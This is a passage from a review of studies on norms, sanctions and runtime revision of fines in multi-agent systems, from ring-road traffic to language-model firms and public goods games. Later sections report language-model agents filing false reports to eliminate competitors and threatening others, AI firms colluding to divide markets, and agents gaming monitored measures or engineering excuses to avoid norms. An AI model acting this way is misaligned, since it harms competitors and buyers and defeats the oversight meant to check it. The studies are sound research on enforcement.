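No published experiment appears to test norms and sanctions against a well-tuned controller on the same task. The nearest is a study of markets, Ygge and Akkermans's *Decentralized Markets Versus Central Control* (1999). It examined Huberman and Clearwater's claim that agents trading cooled air could control the temperature of an office building better than conventional controllers.

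Ygge and Akkermans simulated 100 offices along a single air duct. Each office could take up to half of the cooling that reached it, so those at the far end depended on what the others left. They measured success by how evenly the offices kept to their chosen temperatures. An auction-based market beat conventional controllers that worked separately in each office, but its agents had information about the whole building before the auction began, and the controllers did not. When Ygge and Akkermans gave a conventional controller the same information, it performed much better than the market.

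They then designed a better market. Each office stated how much cooling it would buy at different prices, and an auctioneer found the price at which demand matched supply. This market did as well as the fully informed controller, although each office used only its own data. Its advantage was that it needed less shared information, which matters when components have different owners. However, the study assumed that agents stated their needs truthfully, so it didn't test what happens when they lie.

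Rosenthal's comparison likewise has agents but no norms. The language model was much better than the predictive controller at reaching new targets far from normal conditions, where its error was at most about 36% of the controller's. It was about ten times worse at holding a target steady against disturbances. A second language model also failed at disturbances, and its results did not clearly confirm the advantage with new targets. Rosenthal concludes that predictive control should remain the default for routine regulation. Much of a plant's work may therefore involve no autonomous agent that a norm could govern.

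*Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) compares a PID controller and two predictive controllers on the same set of water tanks, scoring them on how far the levels strayed from their targets and how sharply each controller changed its settings. A similar test at the filling station would give the halfway rule and the five sanctions the same valve and the same sensor readings. With an honest valve agent and a clogged valve whose behavior has settled, the halfway rule would probably do about as well as the sanctions with much less effort. The operator should then repeat the test with a contractor that profits from underfilled bottles and reports its own levels.

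## How can sanctions be revised while the system is running?

Agents can fully obey a norm without achieving its purpose. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10 km road that every car should clear within 35 minutes. The speed limit is 15 km/h, and the fine for breaking it is €10,000. A car that keeps to the limit takes at least 40 minutes and misses the target, so stricter enforcement would make more drivers late.

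The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the trip to 30 minutes, or apply the limit only in heavy traffic. The designer could also keep the limit and cut the fine to €5, so that more drivers ignore it. This is a strange way to fix a bad rule, because drivers who obey out of conviction will still be late. It makes most sense when the designer can change the fines but not the rules.

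A norm can also work at one time and fail at another. Suppose cars from one end of a narrow road always go first. This works in light traffic, but when many cars arrive at that end, the queue at the other end grows too long. Designers can't foresee every such case, so some researchers have built systems that revise norms or sanctions at runtime, using data on how well the system is doing. The filling plant has fixed limits and no way to revise them at runtime.

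### Drivers with budgets

*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) is the most detailed study of revising fines. It simulates cars on a two-lane ring road, where the city wants short trips and few halted cars. The city has two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance to the car ahead. Each norm consists of a condition and a fine for violating it, such as "stay below 50 km/h or pay €100".

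Each driver ranks the possible combinations of speed and distance, and has a budget for each violation, which is the most it will pay. It chooses the highest-ranked combination it can afford. A driver with a budget of 2 for speeding will speed if the fine is 0, 1 or 2, and obey if it is 3. The chance of getting caught doesn't affect this choice, because the monitor detects every violation.

The simulation had four types of driver. Two like to drive fast and close to the car ahead; one will pay up to 2 per violation and the other up to 1. The third type speeds only when the fine is zero, and the fourth drives slowly even then. If all four types are equally common, at most half the drivers will speed at a fine of 1, a quarter at a fine of 2, and none at a fine of 3. The actual share may be lower because a driver who is willing to pay may be stuck behind a slower car.

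### Learning which violations matter

The budgets show how drivers will respond to a fine, but not whether their obedience helps the city. To find this out, Dell'Anna and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The monitor records the traffic density, whether there is an obstacle, which norms the drivers obey, and whether the city meets its two goals. From these records, the network estimates how likely the city is to meet both goals under each combination of obedience and violation. When this likelihood falls below the designer's target, a program revises the fines, starting with the traffic conditions that give the worst results.

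Suppose the network has learned these probabilities of success for one kind of traffic:

| | Drivers keep their distance | Drivers follow too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers obey the speed limit | 60% | 40% |
| Drivers speed | 90% | 20% |

At present 20% of drivers speed and 70% follow too closely. The city therefore meets its goals 45% of the time, but its target is 80%.

One of the six strategies in the study, naive synergy, checks for each norm whether the city does better when drivers obey it, given how often they currently obey the other norm. With 70% of drivers following too closely, success averages 46% when drivers obey the speed limit and 41% when they speed. For the other norm, success averages 66% when drivers keep their distance and 36% when they don't. The program therefore raises both fines to reduce speeding and close following.

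If everyone then obeys both norms, the city's success rate is 60%, which is still too low. But drivers now keep their distance, and when they do, speeding raises the success rate from 60% to 90%. The next revision under naive synergy therefore encourages speeding instead of discouraging it. This is the right direction, though the previous revision went the wrong way.

The strategy called n-CPT sensitivity analysis (CPT stands for conditional probability table) considers both norms together. If x is the share of drivers who speed and y the share who follow too closely, the probability of success is:

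**0.6(1 − x)(1 − y) + 0.4(1 − x)y + 0.9x(1 − y) + 0.2xy**

The strategy looks for changes in x and y that are just large enough to reach the target. Here, speeding could rise from 20% to 67% while close following falls from 70% to zero, which meets the 80% target exactly. The strategy gives the size of each change as well as its direction, and it avoids moving in the wrong direction.

The program then turns the recommendation into fines, starting close to the current ones and trying fines further away until it finds a pair whose ceilings fit. With equal numbers of each type of driver, a speeding fine of 1 would allow at most 50% of drivers to speed, so that fine has to be 0. The fine for following too closely has to be 3, because any lower fine leaves some drivers willing to pay it.

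Relying on ceilings can make the program set a higher fine than necessary. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a norm that 30% of agents violate when the fine is 0. To reduce violations, the program looks for a fine with a ceiling below 30%, and the lowest such fine is 4. A fine of 2 would have been enough, but only trying it would show this.

A simpler version, naive sensitivity analysis, calculates the change needed in each norm as if the other stayed the same, then changes both. In the example above, it would require the share of drivers who follow too closely to fall by 117 percentage points, which is impossible when the share is 70%. The other three strategies are combined synergy, which targets the best cell in the table regardless of what drivers are doing now, and two refinements that also take into account which violations usually accompany failure.

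### The ring-road experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the strategies in 12 settings, combining three populations with four pairs of norms. One population was an even mix, one had 75% cautious drivers, and in one the drivers who pay most made up 75%. The speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second, and the minimum distance was 1 or 2 metres. The fine for breaking each norm could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 16 pairs of fines. The program could choose a different pair for each of two traffic conditions, 40 cars with an obstacle or 80 cars without one, so there were 16 × 16 = 256 configurations.

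A configuration counted as optimal if it reached the target. Depending on the setting, between 3 and 96 of the 256 configurations (1.2% to 37.5%) did so. The word "optimal" is generous in some settings, because the targets ranged from 50% to 99%. In one setting, an optimal configuration could miss the city's goals half the time.

They started each strategy from every possible configuration and counted how many revisions it needed to find an optimal one. With 96 to find, every strategy needed between 1.1 and 1.4 revisions on average. The differences were much larger in the hardest setting, which had only three:

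| Strategy | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|
| n-CPT sensitivity analysis | 12.2 |
| Naive synergy | 20.6 |
| State-based (a refinement of combined synergy) | 32.8 |
| Synergy+MLE (another refinement) | 36.0 |
| Combined synergy | 38.4 |
| Naive sensitivity analysis | 52.3 |

Even the best strategy had bad luck from some starting points, and once took 162 revisions.

The paper compares these results with a random search, which it says would explore 98.8% of the configurations on average, or about 253. That is a mistake. It is true that 98.8% of the configurations are not optimal, but a random search rarely has to go through all of them before it finds one that is. Imagine shuffling the 256 configurations like a pack of cards. The three optimal ones divide the other 253 into four stretches, which have the same average length of about 63. A search that never repeats a configuration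 therefore finds the first optimal one after this many tries on average:

**(256 + 1)/(3 + 1) ≈ 64**

This is a quarter of the configurations. It amounts to about 63 revisions, since the starting configuration doesn't count as one.

In the hardest setting, the best strategy is therefore about five times as fast as random search, not about twenty times as the paper's figures imply. The worst strategy saves only about a sixth of the revisions. In the easiest setting, random search would need between two and three tries on average, not the 160 (62.5% of the configurations) that the paper gives, so the strategies save about half a revision at most. In two other easy settings, n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed slightly more revisions than random search would (2.2 against 2.0, and 3.8 against 3.2).

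A systematic search might be a stronger baseline. Each simulation went through both traffic conditions, so a single run could test one pair of fines in each. If the fines in one condition don't affect the results in the other, 16 runs are enough to test every pair in both conditions and pick the best combination. In the hardest setting, only n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed fewer runs than this on average.

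Clever strategies should matter more when there are many norms, because ten norms with four possible fines each allow more than a million sets of fines for each traffic condition, too many to test one by one. But the network would then have to learn the probability of success for 1,024 combinations of obedience and violation, many of which would hardly ever occur. Dell'Anna and colleagues left the question of how well their approach scales for later work.

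The number of revisions also matters because, on a real road, drivers would be subject to each unsuccessful set of fines for as long as the program needed to collect data on it.

### Errors in monitoring and in preferences

The ring-road program receives perfect information about violations. A less reliable monitor would make its estimates of how much obedience helps less accurate. Suppose the city meets its goals 90% of the time when drivers obey a norm and 30% of the time when they violate it, and violations make up 10% of cases. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a third of the reported violations are false. If these errors are unrelated to the city's success, the recorded success rate will be 50% after a reported violation and 89% otherwise. Obedience then appears to raise the success rate by 39 percentage points instead of 60, and the program might leave a useful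 fine too low.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also assume that the program has accurate data on the drivers' preferences and that these preferences never change. They suggest that agents could declare their preferences when they join the system, or that the system could learn them from behaviour. Drivers could easily abuse declarations by understating their budgets. For example, if a driver who would pay 2 to speed declares a budget of 1, the program will calculate that a fine of 2 is enough to stop the driver, who will instead pay the fine and keep speeding.

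Preferences learned from behaviour can go out of date. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that new norms may change what agents want, though they did not test this case. If that happened, the program would have to recalculate its ceilings and reconsider its old data, since a set of fines that failed under the old preferences might succeed under the new ones.

### Changing the enforcement process

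A system can revise its norms as well as its fines. In their 2025 model, Yan and colleagues divide norm revision into three steps: detecting that a norm needs to change, designing a replacement, and putting it into force. In their example, a norm about orders qualifies for redesign once agents have failed to fulfil it three times. An agent called Alice is then obliged to design a new version within two minutes. After that, the system can create, modify or remove norms without stopping.

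The model doesn't specify how to design a better norm, so Alice has to do the hardest part. Three failures may occur because the norm is unrealistic, a machine has broken down, or an agent is ignoring its orders. Only the first is a good reason to rewrite the norm.

In *Perspectives on Regulation Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan lists three norms for the agent that handles an order on the skateboard assembly line in São Paulo. The agent must get the axle assembly installed once an order arrives, the wheels fitted once the axle assembly is installed, and the axle assembly tightened once the wheels are on. A revised norm requires the tightening as soon as the axle assembly is installed, so a board can go to the tightening station while the wheel station is busy.

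In 2026, Yan and colleagues extended the model from the norms to the machinery of enforcement. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Regulation Management System for Multi-Agent Systems*, state that no earlier work had adapted this part of a system at runtime. The trigger in their examples is a bottleneck in enforcement, and the response depends on the circumstances:

- If time is critical, the line drops the evaluation step and goes straight from detecting a violation to the sanction.
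- If the load is high and one central organisation does all the enforcement, the line shares the work with the agents at the workstations. They use a common set of rules but make their own decisions.

The overloaded central enforcer in the earlier example took half a second per case while three cases arrived every second, so it had a backlog of 60 after a minute. If evaluation takes 0.3 seconds of that half-second, dropping it lets the enforcer handle five cases a second and clear the backlog in 30 seconds. If three workstation agents each work at the enforcer's original speed, together they can handle six cases a second and clear the backlog in 20 seconds.

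Sharing the work looks better on these numbers, and it keeps the evaluation step. But the workstation agents may decide inconsistently, and they also have boards to assemble. Dropping evaluation needs no extra agents, but it is risky when many reports are false, as with the level sensor at the filling plant, because no agent checks them before the sanction.

Norms also govern these changes. Under one rule, a bottleneck counts in certain conditions as a need for a new process, and another rule obliges a governor agent to introduce that process. The whole design can therefore be expressed as norms, but the governor, like Bob in the earlier example, can fail to do its duty, and this failure would come when enforcement is already overloaded.

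The example norms in Yan and colleagues' slides from March 2026 give no threshold for a bottleneck, and none of them restores the evaluation step when the rush is over. If work is both urgent and heavy, both conditions hold, and the examples don't specify whether the line should make one change or both.

Yan and colleagues built a prototype of the skateboard case and published its code, showing that software can make such changes. They don't report how long cases waited before and after a change, how many boards the line completed, or how many mistaken sanctions got through without evaluation. The claim that adaptation makes the line more resilient is therefore supported only by the design.

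### Learning from past cases

In Yan and colleagues' approach, designers decide in advance how to respond to a bottleneck. The system in *Robust regulation adaptation in multi-agent systems* (Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) instead learns its responses from experience. In the simulation, 12 computers pass a file to one another over a network with limited capacity. One rule limits how much of its bandwidth a computer may use, and another limits how many others it may send the file to at once. The network clogs if these limits are too loose and wastes capacity if they are too tight.

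Three assistant agents, each responsible for a group of computers, revise the limits every 50 time steps. Each assistant describes the current situation with seven numbers, such as the share of computers that already have the file. It looks up the most similar situations it has stored and averages the limits used in them, giving more weight to those that worked well. The assistants then vote on the new limits and keep the old ones if there is a tie. After 50 steps, each assistant records how much the file has spread. The assistants use a hand-written rule until they have stored some situations.

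With adaptive limits, the file reached every computer in 732.6 time steps on average, about 8% fewer than the 793.1 steps the same system took with fixed limits. A simplified version of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing protocol, took 986.2 steps, so most of the adaptive system's advantage over BitTorrent came from other features of its design, such as the assistants' advice on which computers to contact. But the adaptive system put about 69% more load on the network than BitTorrent did.

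Campos and colleagues use no sanctions and don't monitor violations, which saves the resources that monitoring would use. They made some or all of the computers exceed the limits by up to 100%. In the worst case, the spread took 16% longer with adaptive limits and 24% longer with fixed ones. The assistants responded to the poorer performance by tightening the rules for everyone.

Lowering the limit to offset violations protects the system but disadvantages those who obey. Suppose the network works best when computers send to three others on average, and half of them send to twice as many as the rules allow. The assistants could reach that average by setting the limit at two. The obedient computers would then send to two others and the violators to four, so the violators would keep their advantage and the others would be worse off. Fines at least fall on the agents that the monitor reports.

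The ring-road program needs information about the agents' preferences and whether they obey, whereas the assistants need only a good measure of the system's performance and enough past cases that resemble the present one. The assistants would therefore work poorly on a new kind of fault. The ring-road program would also have to collect new data, but it could use the drivers' budgets to predict how they would respond to fines it had never tried.

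### When agents and rules adapt to each other

Campos and colleagues warn of the "instability inherent to changes". This instability gets worse when agents and rules adjust to each other at the same time. Suppose an operator wants a violation rate of 20%. For every 4 percentage points above this target, it raises the fine by 1 the following week, and it lowers the fine by the same amount for every 4 points below. A fine of 10 produces a rate of exactly 20%, and each extra unit of fine reduces the rate by 4 points.

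If agents respond to a new fine at once, this rule is perfect. A fine of 5 leads to a violation rate of 40%, so the operator raises the fine to 10 and the rate drops to 20%. But if agents respond to the fine they experienced the week before, the same rule never settles:

| Week | Fine | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% |
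| 6 | 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 5 | 40% |

In week 2 the operator sees no improvement and raises the fine again, although the first increase was enough. By the time the violations disappear, the fine is far too high, and the operator then cuts it too much. Week 7 is the same as week 1, so the cycle repeats for as long as the rule stays in force.

If the operator changes the fine half as much each time, the swings die out. It can also revise the fine only every second week, so that it sees the full effect of the first increase and leaves the fine at 10. Campos and colleagues chose their interval of 50 time steps so that new limits could influence the agents before the assistants judged them. The right interval depends on how fast the agents learn, which the operator may not know, and a longer interval keeps a bad fine in force for longer.

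Neither the ring-road drivers nor the file-sharing computers adapted in this way. The drivers had fixed budgets, and the computers that broke the limits exceeded them by a fixed percentage. The experiments therefore show that a system can adjust its rules to agents whose habits stay the same, which is easier than adjusting them to agents that adapt.

Agents that understand how the rules change could also exploit the process. The ring-road program lowers a fine when its records suggest that obedience hurts the city. A group of drivers who want a lower speeding fine could obey the limit while braking needlessly, so that traffic jams coincide with obedience. Workers do something similar when they slow down a factory by following every regulation to the letter. The city could test a lower fine for a month before adopting it, but the same drivers could keep traffic flowing well during the trial.

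## Do sanctions work on agents that learn, including language models?

The ring-road drivers knew every fine in advance and compared it with a fixed budget, but many agents start with less information. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to prefer the actions that have brought higher rewards. For such an agent, a sanction is a negative reward, and it must work out what caused the penalty.

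Learning from a sanction is hard when it arrives late. If the valve agent loses 12 points for a bottle it filled a minute ago, and has filled four more since, it may attribute the loss to the wrong bottle. Chance also makes learning harder. In the earlier example, a flow test took 3 points from the agent and cut the risk of a report from 47.5% to 13.5%. With a sanction of 12 points per report, testing leaves the agent better off by an average of 1.08 points per bottle. But the sanction on any one bottle is either 12 points or nothing, and careless filling often goes unpunished. The agent has to fill about 180 bottles with the test and 180 without it before the average difference is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could shift it.

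Becker's argument for checking rarely and fining heavily looks worse for agents of this kind:

| Share of bottles checked | Sanction per report | Bottles needed with and without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 180 each |
| 10% | 120 | 2,900 each |
| 1% | 1,200 | 30,000 each |

A risk-neutral agent that knows the odds would take the same care in every row. In the last row, an agent that has to learn the odds would need two months of production, at 1,000 bottles a day, to do so. The operator could save time by telling the agent the odds, but only if the agent can use that information. Language models can, so the wording of a rule may affect their behavior as much as the fine does.

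### Learning to enforce

Agents that sanction each other also have to learn to punish, which is difficult because punishing takes effort and usually brings the punisher no immediate reward. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried to solve this problem by making every sanction public. Their agents show disapproval by hitting one another with a beam. Whenever one agent is within range of another, all the agents learn whether the first one fired and what it could see at the time.

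Each agent trains a classifier on this shared record to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. Each agent also has a built-in incentive to punish what the group punishes. In two simulated problems where individuals gain by leaving the work to others, this design reduced free-riding and raised each agent's returns.

The agents share their sanctions but not their rewards, which suits systems with many owners. A company may want to keep its software's reward private, and a human driver can honk at a self-driving car but can't broadcast a reward signal. But the classifier strengthens whatever pattern of punishment arises first, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting norm may be arbitrary. If the first punishments are mistakes, agents may learn to repeat them.

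Arbitrary rules can be useful, though. Köster and colleagues (2022) studied "silly rules", which neither help nor harm anyone directly. They used a hand-written classifier instead of a learned one, and found that it could help agents learn both to comply and to enforce. A silly rule can help agents learn enforcement, probably because each violation gives them another chance to practise punishing.

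Learned enforcement can also serve a norm that nobody outside the group wants. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes pricing algorithms, studied by Calvano and colleagues, that learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one algorithm undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. The sanctions worked, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

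### Keeping violations separate from rewards

A designer who controls the learning process doesn't have to punish violations with a fixed penalty. Alcaraz (2026) argues against doing so in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, because a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because a violation would cancel a negative reward, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

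Alcaraz's agent instead learns two estimates for each action: the reward it can expect and the number of violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. In one example, a driverless taxi has to collect a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
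| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h to a parking spot | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h to a parking spot | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h to a parking spot | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. With a fine of 30 per violation, it would have stopped on the road, because 100 minus 30 is still more than 60.

A separate program decides what counts as a violation by weighing arguments from the parties involved. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop briefly on the road to let passengers in. The police argue that this exception lapses when a parking spot is nearby.

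An agent that puts avoiding violations first would give up any amount of reward to make a violation slightly less likely, the same drawback as with BOID's fixed priorities. Alcaraz therefore suggests a tolerance for small differences in expected violations. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, another has 0.2 violations and a reward of 15, and a third has one violation and a reward of 20. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent takes the second. The tolerance also prevents the agent from rejecting a good action over a tiny difference between two estimates that are still changing.

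Alcaraz tested the design on a 10 by 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. In another version, which had no penalty for waiting without a passenger, the taxi unexpectedly learned to wait until evening so that it could speed legally, and it earned the maximum of 140.5 points. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness suspended the speed limit.

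Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed outside. Alcaraz proposes that the agent also track whether it caused the exception itself and, if it did, count its later behaviour against it. The problem matters for any system of excuses, because an agent that learns from sanctions will also learn which excuses work.

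### When agents can report each other

The taxi had a reliable judge. In an open marketplace, the evidence may come from competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when language-model agents can report one another and a report can lead to removal, after which an agent earns nothing. They used three competitive environments:

- **Advertising.** Agents write social media posts for a product, and 64 simulated users each vote for a favourite. An agent's reward is its number of votes.
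- **Chatbots.** Agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the winner.
- **Fishery.** Agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 a round, and the stock regrows unless they overfish it.

Each simulation ran for 15 rounds. The prompts contained norms adapted from real documents, including Meta's advertising rules and a United Nations code for fisheries. The researchers set up half the agents to comply, calling them good, and produced the other half, the bad agents, in two ways. They trained some models further on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising or fishing. They instructed others to win at all costs, in some versions with a hint or an order to misuse the reporting system.

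At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent immediately. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the retrained bad agents filed mostly false reports, and the good agents were removed nearly as fast as the bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reporting. One of them said it was reporting a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened other agents or asked them to report a third agent.

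An agent in the advertising market gains from a false report because every competitor, honest or not, takes votes. With 16 agents sharing 64 votes, the average is 4 each, and removing any one agent raises the average for the rest to about 4.3. When agents make such reports, the false-alarm rate in the compliance condition comes close to the detection rate, so the threat of removal gives an agent little reason to behave well.

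The same retrained agents filed mostly accurate reports in the fishery. Removing an agent leaves the fish it would have caught in the lake, so removing one that takes 100 fish a round is more profitable than removing one that takes 20. The most profitable target is therefore usually the agent that is overfishing, and even a bad agent benefited from reporting honestly. Agents ordered to win at all costs, however, filed many false reports in the fishery too. Under the simple rule, most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

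### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that another agent reports.
- **Checked** sends each report to a small language model, which looks at the accused agent's last three rounds and confirms or rejects the report. Only a confirmed report leads to removal.
- **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked: if the model rejects a report, the mechanism removes the reporter.
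- **RepVote** gives each agent a reliability score and checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two-thirds.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report adds a larger penalty than the last, so the reporter needs more valid reports to make up for it.

The last two mechanisms calculate the score as follows:

**reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)**

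Every agent starts at two-thirds, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. In RepVote, the penalty is the number of false reports. In EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For an agent that has made no valid reports, this gives:

| False reports | RepVote score | Valid reports needed to recover | EscRepVote score | Valid reports needed to recover |
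|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

The escalation in EscRepVote limits how many false reports an agent can offset with true ones. Out of 300 reports, an agent could make 100 false ones under RepVote without its score ever falling below the starting value. It could make 42 if each false report counted three times as much as a true one, but without escalation, and only nine under EscRepVote.

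To compare the mechanisms, the researchers tracked two rates over the 15 rounds. The true removal rate is the share of violators that a mechanism has removed, and the false removal rate is the share of compliant agents that it has removed. They combined the two into a score on which 1 is no better than removing agents at random. If both rates rise steadily, a score of 2 means that a violator is twice as likely as a compliant agent to have been removed. There were 12 settings, one for each combination of environment and type of bad agent. The first three columns below are for the retrained agents:

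| Mechanism | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The best mechanism had half the false removal rate of the naive one at the same true removal rate. EscRepVote was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, though first in only four.

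Backfire did best when agents were told to abuse reporting, because it removed them as soon as they abused it. It also punished honest mistakes the most harshly, and it did worse than chance with retrained chatbots. In the advertising market with agents told only to win, Backfire had removed as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but about twice as many compliant agents. EscRepVote responds to a false report by giving that agent's later reports less weight, and never removes the agent for it. This is a gentler way to grade sanctions, and it suits systems where the checker is sometimes wrong.

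Small differences between the scores may be noise. When the researchers reran EscRepVote in some settings with half as many simulations, its advertising score for retrained agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The labels are also imperfect. A more expensive judge agreed with the labels for 81% to 89% of agents and found violations that the cheaper judge had missed, so some of the "compliant" agents that the mechanisms removed had probably broken a norm. The tests also did not include agents that try to deceive the checking model.

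### Written principles and fines in a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested sanctions milder than removal on language models that ran competing firms. Two firms sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make in every round. The more they made in total, the lower the price. Economists call this a Cournot market.

The firms could collude without communicating by specializing in different products. The study set out to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. In the version where collusion was clearest, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, each earns about 1,444 a round and buyers pay about 63 a unit. If each makes only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800 and buyers pay 70.

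Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by specialisation, which is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, and concentration, which is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. In the example, concentration rises from 0.54 under competition to 1 when one firm has the whole market. They compared both measures with the competitive level and assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A complete division of the market falls in tier 4.

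The experiment included 90 simulations under each of three conditions, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash running firms that competed against the same model or a different one. In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program monitored output and applied sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

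| Condition | Average tier | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written principles | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

The written principles made little difference overall, and their effect depended on the model. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Monitoring and sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings, but they had to be used constantly. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

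Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition like the one for the valve agent: the chance of a sanction times its size must be at least the extra profit from colluding. In the example, colluding earns an extra 356 a round and the first fine would be 630, so a 56% chance of that fine would be enough. But their condition leaves out false alarms. If competing firms also had a 20% chance of a fine, the chance for colluding firms would have to be about 72%.

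The comparison doesn't show that the fines caused the improvement. Firms in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities". Firms with only the written principles received no such feedback. The advice also closely matched the outcome measures, because the program monitored specialisation and concentration, the same two quantities the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could improve its score by making a little of everything, whether or not buyers benefited. Firms' total profit fell by 16%, but the researchers attribute this to the fines as well as to reduced collusion.

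The market was also simple, with only two firms and no direct communication. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

### Paying to punish or reward

A program applied the sanctions in that market at no cost to the firms. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied whether language models would themselves pay for enforcement. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

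Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, members could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If all seven agents join the same group, each token contributed returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of all 20. The others would have to spend six tokens punishing it to cancel that gain.

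| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Rounds choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but it relied almost entirely on rewards. Rewards leave the group with more tokens than punishments do, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less on average than the models that don't. With o3-mini on its highest setting, agents earned 37 tokens a round on average, less than the 40 they would have had if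 nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily produce cooperation. All the models in the study are now old, so the ranking may not apply to current ones. The game also doesn't show how much the sanctions helped, because the agents chose their own groups. A model already inclined to cooperate might have joined the group with sanctions, but it might have contributed just as much without them. Sanctions also had less chance to work than in a real community, because the agents saw one another under new labels every round and couldn't keep track of who had punished whom.

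Other experiments suggest that the model matters at least as much as the sanction. Anagnou and Salge describe a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decide how much to give each other. When agents could punish each other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so sparingly and did slightly better, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. In simulations by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents could also punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats.

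### Agents whose workings nobody designed

The theory behind normative systems does not easily account for these differences between models. A BOID agent ranks its obligations and desires in an order its designer chose, and Fagundes and colleagues' agents maximise a reward the designer can look up. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast such explicitly programmed agents with language models, whose behaviour comes from a "big black box" of knowledge acquired in training.

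Anagnou and Salge object that research on normative multi-agent systems usually defines the emergence of a norm by the mechanism that spreads it among agents, such as learning or punishment. This is reasonable when researchers build the agents themselves. With language models, researchers may not know which mechanism is at work, so they can't use such a definition to determine whether a norm exists.

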